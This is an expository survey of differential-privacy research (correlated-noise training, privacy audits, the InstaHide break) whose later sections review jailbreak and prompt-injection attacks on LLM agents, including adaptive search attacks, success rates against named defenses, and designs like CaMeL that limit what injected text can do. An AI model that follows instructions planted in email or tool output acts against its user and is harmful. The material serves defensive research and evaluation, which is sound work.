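Sergey Denisov, McMahan, Keith Rush, Smith and Thakurta connected matrix factorization to DP-FTRL in 2022 and computed the best matrices for a single pass over the data. Most training makes several passes, so one person's gradients affect several columns of C. Finding the worst-case combined effect can be computationally intractable. Choquette-Choo and colleagues made it manageable by shuffling the data once and keeping the same order in every pass. Their method needed no amplification and outperformed amplified DP-SGD at ε as low as about 2.

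Their method needed a lot of memory because it kept a noise vector as large as the model for every step. That would be 2.6 billion numbers for the first Gboard model's 2,000 rounds, and two trillion for a model with a billion parameters. In 2023 Thakurta and six colleagues introduced a banded version, in which each gradient affects only b consecutive rows of Cg. If nobody's data is reused within b steps, one person's contributions never overlap. This simplifies the privacy analysis and also allows amplification where random sampling is possible. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) explains that the banded method becomes DP-SGD when b = 1 and unamplified matrix factorization when b equals the number of steps. Developers can therefore combine amplification with correlated noise.

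The change from trees to matrices also improved Gboard, lowering ε for the model in Spain from 5.37 to 3.42 with no additional phones. But the banded version loses accuracy if training runs longer than planned or phones return sooner than expected. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) solved most of this problem with BLT, a mechanism that keeps about four gradually fading totals of past noise instead of hundreds of separate vectors. BLT clearly beat the tree in their tests on production models. Thakurta co-wrote the theory paper behind BLT (listed in Pillutla, 2025, *Near-Optimal Private Learning with Correlated Noise Mechanisms*).

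### Why correlated noise wins, and what 2026 added

For several years, the evidence for using correlated noise in training was mostly empirical. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, including Thakurta, proved that it can outperform independent noise in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). For estimating an average with a learning rate of 0.001, their formulas imply that the best correlated noise makes the error due to privacy about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. For linear regression with d parameters, the gain can be as large as d/log d.

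In directions where the data carry little information, gradients are too weak to push the model back after noise has moved it. Independent noise accumulates in those directions, whereas correlated noise largely cancels out. The error with correlated noise therefore depends on the number of directions in which the data vary substantially, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters.

The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it compares the methods without amplification and in one very long pass over the data. The sharpest result for regression also omits clipping, which the algorithm needs to be private, although the researchers extend the result to the private version under further assumptions. Correlated noise also did better in experiments where both methods used amplification. In *Back to Square Roots* (2025), ten passes over CIFAR-10 at ε = 9 gave 44.6%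 accuracy with DP-SGD and 61.8% with the best correlated noise.

Papers from 2026 mostly reduce costs or combine the two techniques better:

- Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, return to the simple scheme that subtracts a fraction of the previous noise. They regenerate that noise from the random number generator's saved state instead of storing it, so the method needs almost no extra memory. On larger models it took at most 2% longer than DP-SGD and was more accurate.
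- Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, sample each batch at random from everyone who has not taken part in the last b − 1 steps. The original banded method split people into b fixed groups and sampled from one group at a time, which left less randomness. The new scheme gives better accuracy at moderate and large ε.
- *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) presents a memory-efficient factorization for several passes, with higher accuracy than earlier ones on two image sets and a set of film reviews.

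These results don't establish which matrix is best for a given model. Researchers usually minimize the average error in the running sums, but Kalinin and colleagues found that the λ with the lowest error often did not produce the most accurate model. *MOMENT-DP* (November 2026) examines the related question of how to evaluate correlated noise when training uses momentum.

### Large models and the √p cost

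By 2021 researchers were fine-tuning large language models privately with good results, even though the bound on excess risk grows with √p. Xuechen Li, Thakurta and colleagues offered an explanation in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022). DP-SGD adds noise in all p directions, but noise does little harm in a direction where the loss barely changes. If the gradients lie mostly in a few directions, the excess risk depends on the number of those directions instead of p. If the gradients of the hospital's 10-billion-parameter model lay mostly in 10,000 directions, the excess risk due to privacy would fall from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

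Li and colleagues proved this for convex losses. They then measured gradients while fine-tuning language models and found that a few directions accounted for most of the gradients' size. Because fine-tuning is not convex, these results support the explanation but do not prove it. They also provide little evidence about training from scratch, when a model has yet to learn which directions matter.

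Pretraining on public data helps private models far more than it helps ordinary ones. Arun Ganesh, Thakurta and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023). A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training has to find a good one before descending to its floor. Finding one is hard with noisy gradients, but pretraining on public data can do it, even if those data differ somewhat from the private data. Private training then only has to complete the descent, which is close to a convex problem. The researchers constructed problems where private training provably fails without public data and succeeds with it, and their experiments on images and speech were consistent with the explanation. Google pretrains Gboard's models on public web text to get the same practical benefit. Differential privacy then protects what people type,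 but not personal information in the web text, such as a phone number.

With Papernot and others, Thakurta found that tempered sigmoids, which limit the size of a neuron's output, suit DP-SGD better than the usual unbounded activation functions because clipping then discards less of the gradient. With Shuang Song and Om Thakkar, he showed that setting the clipping length too low can ruin a model, while a well-chosen length can remove the dependence on p for some convex problems. He also helped develop private methods for recommending items from users' ratings and for personalizing models. In the personalization method, users share one privately trained representation, and each fits their own small model on top of it.

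Language models trained privately from scratch still lag behind ordinary ones. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google trained it using DP-SGD with random sampling, which is feasible in a data center, rather than correlated noise. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so protection is much weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences.

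A developer can also leave the model unchanged and protect the text it generates. InvisibleInk, by Vishnu Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), lets an ordinary language model write new text based on sensitive documents, such as medical notes. For each new token, the model scores the possible next tokens once with each document in a batch and once with no document. The algorithm clips the difference each document makes, averages the results and draws the token at random. Language models normally draw tokens this way, and the randomness provides the privacy, so the algorithm adds no separate noise. InvisibleInk needs about an eighth of the computation of earlier methods for text of the same quality, but every token still requires many runs of the model and uses some of the privacy budget.

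## Testing privacy guarantees and LLM defenses by attack (2020–2026)

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on how much a model can leak about its training data, and a successful attack gives a lower bound. If an attacker can often tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, the true ε, which measures privacy loss, must be high enough to allow that. Researchers call this a privacy audit, and Thakurta has worked on audits since at least 2021. Most LLM defenses have no such proof, so attacks are the main way to test them.

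### How an attack measures ε

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, set up the test as a game. An attacker picks two datasets that differ in one record, a trainer secretly runs DP-SGD on one of them, and the attacker guesses which. Over many rounds, the attacker will sometimes claim that the extra record was there when it wasn't (the false positive rate, FP) and sometimes miss it (the false negative rate, FN). If the training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then

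FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and FN + e^ε · FP ≥ 1 − δ.

The smallest ε that satisfies both inequalities is a lower bound on the true one.

In one test, the trainer trained a model on CIFAR-10 images with a proven ε of 4, and the attacker could only query the finished model. The attacker detected the extra record 1.7% of the time when it was present and wrongly reported it 0.2% of the time when it was absent. Without allowing for chance, those rates imply an ε of about 2.1. But 1,000 rounds are too few to measure such small rates precisely, and after allowing for chance, the audit supports only ε ≥ 0.31. Even if the attacker had been right in all 1,000 rounds, the audit could not have established a lower bound on ε above 5.6.

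Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more power. The measured ε rose when the attacker designed the extra record instead of drawing it at random, but only slightly more when the attacker also saw every intermediate model. With a proven ε of 2 on a set of shopping records, choosing a new record at every step raised the measured value from 0.25 to 0.37. Inserting a gradient directly worked even better. The strongest attacker also chose the rest of the dataset, so that the other records produced no gradients that could hide the inserted one. This attacker reached a measured ε of 3.6 against a proven ε of 4.

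The proof for DP-SGD can therefore hardly be improved unless it assumes a weaker attacker. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that trains in private and releases only the finished model. It is less safe in federated learning, where participants can send manipulated gradients and see intermediate models. The low values for weaker attackers could mean either that the model leaks little or that the attack was poor.

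In *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024), Steinke, Nasr, Thakurta and colleagues studied attackers who see only the finished model. They trained 1,024 image classifiers with a standard ε of 8, half of them with a planted record, and their attacks gave a measured ε of only about 1.7. Using smaller batches raised the standard ε to 14, but the measured value was 1.6. When they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model, the measured value stayed near 2 while the standard ε rose from 8 to 26.

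They also proposed a quick estimate of the leak, computed as if the loss were linear. It gave values between 6 and 7 in these cases, and none of their attacks on realistic training exceeded it. However, the estimate does not guarantee a limit on the leak. They constructed a training set that made the model store a trace of every step in its parameters, and an attack on that model reached the full standard bound.

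### Forgetting

Amplification by iteration implies that a model leaks less about examples it saw early in training, but the proof covers only convex losses. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar, Thakurta and eight co-authors tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They added unusual examples to the training data, stopped training on them, and repeatedly attacked the model to see how long it retained them.

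Image, speech and text models all forgot earlier training examples as training continued. In the speech model, planted examples became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 further training steps. Forgetting took longer when an example was unusual or had appeared many times. Examples that were repeated or seen last are therefore the most exposed.

Forgetting depends on randomness that the attacker doesn't know. An attacker who knew all the other data and the exact order of training could replay the process and still detect an example many passes later. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a clustering problem in which one outlier permanently changes the result. They warn that their attacks can't prove a model has forgotten anything, and that developers shouldn't treat forgetting as a substitute for differential privacy.

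### InstaHide

InstaHide, published in 2020, was meant to provide privacy with little loss of accuracy. It blends private images with each other and with public ones, then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. Anyone can train an ordinary model on the results. InstaHide won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. Its inventors also published a challenge with 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones.

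Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. Flipping the signs of pixel values added no protection, because it left their sizes unchanged. Each private image also appeared in many encodings, so the attackers could work out which encodings shared an image and separate it from the rest. In similar tests on standard image sets, the attack took about two hours on one graphics processor and two hours on an ordinary processor. The nine authors, including Thakurta, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

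Carlini and colleagues also proved that, for any nontrivial learning problem, an encoding that remains useful must leak some information. An attacker can do slightly better than chance at telling which of two datasets the encoding came from, even if they differ in only one record. This rules out the near-perfect secrecy of encryption, but not differential privacy, which allows a limited leak. The proof for DP-SGD limits what any future attack can achieve, whereas InstaHide had no proven limit, and the first strong attack on it recovered almost everything.

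### The Attacker Moves Second

For most defenses of language models, as for InstaHide, the usual evidence is that known attacks fail. These defenses aim to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. Jailbreaks are inputs a user writes to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in data the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

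Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that the evidence developers usually give for their LLM defenses is nearly worthless. Developers typically try a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. Real attackers can study a defense and respond to it. The same mistake had misled researchers working on image classifiers for a decade, and simple attacks regularly broke their published defenses. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had also recently bypassed eight language model defenses, with attacks succeeding more than 50% of the time against each.

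Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers used to limit an attacker to small pixel changes and count the resulting mistakes. An attacker on a language model can write any text, "harmful" has no formal definition, and people still find attacks that algorithms miss.

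Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked 12 defenses using algorithms and people. One algorithm trained an attacking model by trial and error. Another had a language model propose and revise candidate attacks, keeping the promising ones. They used a third, based on gradients, against only one defense. More than 500 people entered a contest to break defenses, with $20,000 in prizes. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email while reading text that an attacker has planted.

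| Family | How the defenses work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text restates the user's request or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
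| Secret signals | A hidden check looks for signs that planted text has changed the model's behavior | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The prompting defenses failed against the same kinds of attack that worked on undefended models. Training on known attacks didn't protect models against new ones. Filters missed injections that looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block many legitimate messages. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

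PIGuard did relatively well against attacks, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the completion rate fell from 74% without a defense to 39% with PIGuard. Protect AI's filter also cut the rate to 39% but stopped far fewer attacks.

The clearest support for the paper's argument comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. The model resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the search algorithm succeeded against it in 75% of cases, so the standard test alone would have made the model look safe.

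Thakurta had a limited part in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Thakurta is not among the five main contributors listed in the paper's contribution note. According to the note, Chawin Sitawarin built the search attack, inspired by an early result with AlphaEvolve that Shuang Song and Thakurta had demonstrated, and everyone helped edit the paper and frame its message.

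### How far the results reach

The attack success rates depend heavily on the underlying model. The table's AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.3. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of cases against PIGuard and 47% against Spotlighting, down from 75% without it. The drop with Spotlighting suggests that prompting defenses can help on some models, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that they add no robustness. The drop is weak evidence because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini.

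They also say that the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because they followed each defense's own test procedure where they could. StruQ's 100%, for example, is the rate for making the model print a chosen phrase, which is much easier than making an agent misuse its tools.

Another objection is that the paper assumes an attacker with ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, rather than how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure. The search attack also needed few queries when it succeeded, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and the defense.

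The comparison between people and algorithms is less informative, because up to about 500 people worked on each scenario while the search had one run. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The contest shows that a large crowd will find a successful attack, but not that a typical skilled person is better than the algorithm.

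Rando and colleagues mention a more hopeful view, that a system of imperfect defenses might make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters didn't stop their attacks, but they concede that filters are easy to add and block unsophisticated ones. Whether imperfect defenses are enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which put the attack success rate at 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

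### Tests and defenses since the paper

Later tests support the central claim. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time on their first try and between 8.3% and 19% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates count every attempt, including those by beginners, so they are not comparable with the 90% figures above.

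According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest has recurred since late 2025, with government institutes and major AI companies as partners. By fall 2026, attacks collected from it worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether these low rates meant the problem was solved. Their team at Google DeepMind included three of Thakurta's co-authors from the 2025 paper, but not Thakurta. The team replaced the single search with teams of AI agents that share notes.

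Their strongest attackers could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, even models that had looked robust in the contest. More capable attacking models did better against every target. The results show that a score near zero on last year's attacks is still weak evidence of how a model will do against this year's. They don't show how often an attacker could do damage through a finished product, because the planted instructions asked for harmless actions and the researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model.

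Some developers of defenses have changed how they test. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested its defense against an attacker that had a description of it and 200 tries per case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks, though on only 40 cases. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against fixed attacks. An adaptive attack program made no progress in most of its tests, but the paper explicitly does not count this as evidence of safety, because, as in a privacy audit, the attack may have been too weak.

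### Limiting what an injection can do

Other defenses assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they restrict what can happen next. Narisetty and colleagues compare them to the defense against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers stopped it by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so code outside the model has to enforce the separation.

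Suppose Jane asks an AI agent to find an appointment in her email and add it to her calendar. In a system called CaMeL, a model plans the steps from Jane's request alone, before anything reads the email, so the email can supply a time but can't add a step that forwards her messages to a stranger. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before the agent uses a tool. FIDES uses similar labels. Progent checks every action against rules that allow only what the task needs.

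On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Most of this evidence comes from fixed lists of attacks, which Nasr and colleagues warned against. They left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because, in most of their scenarios, the agent's plan doesn't depend on the planted text, so the attack is bound to fail. That is a good reason to expect these defenses to hold up better, but the paper didn't test this. Five of its fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues recommend separately testing the hard cases, in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do, such as "do what my manager asks in this email".

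Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent with a weak open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one attack template and say the result is consistent with the hope that such defenses are harder to break, but does not prove it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the model's secrets. When ordinary code checked the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But code can recognize a known secret far more easily than a harmful action.

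These designs also depend on correct labels. They normally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so they can fail if someone tricks Jane into pasting in an attacker's text. They restrict the system's actions but don't check whether the information it reads is true, so a planted email could still give her the wrong appointment time. They do little against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is often in the answer itself.
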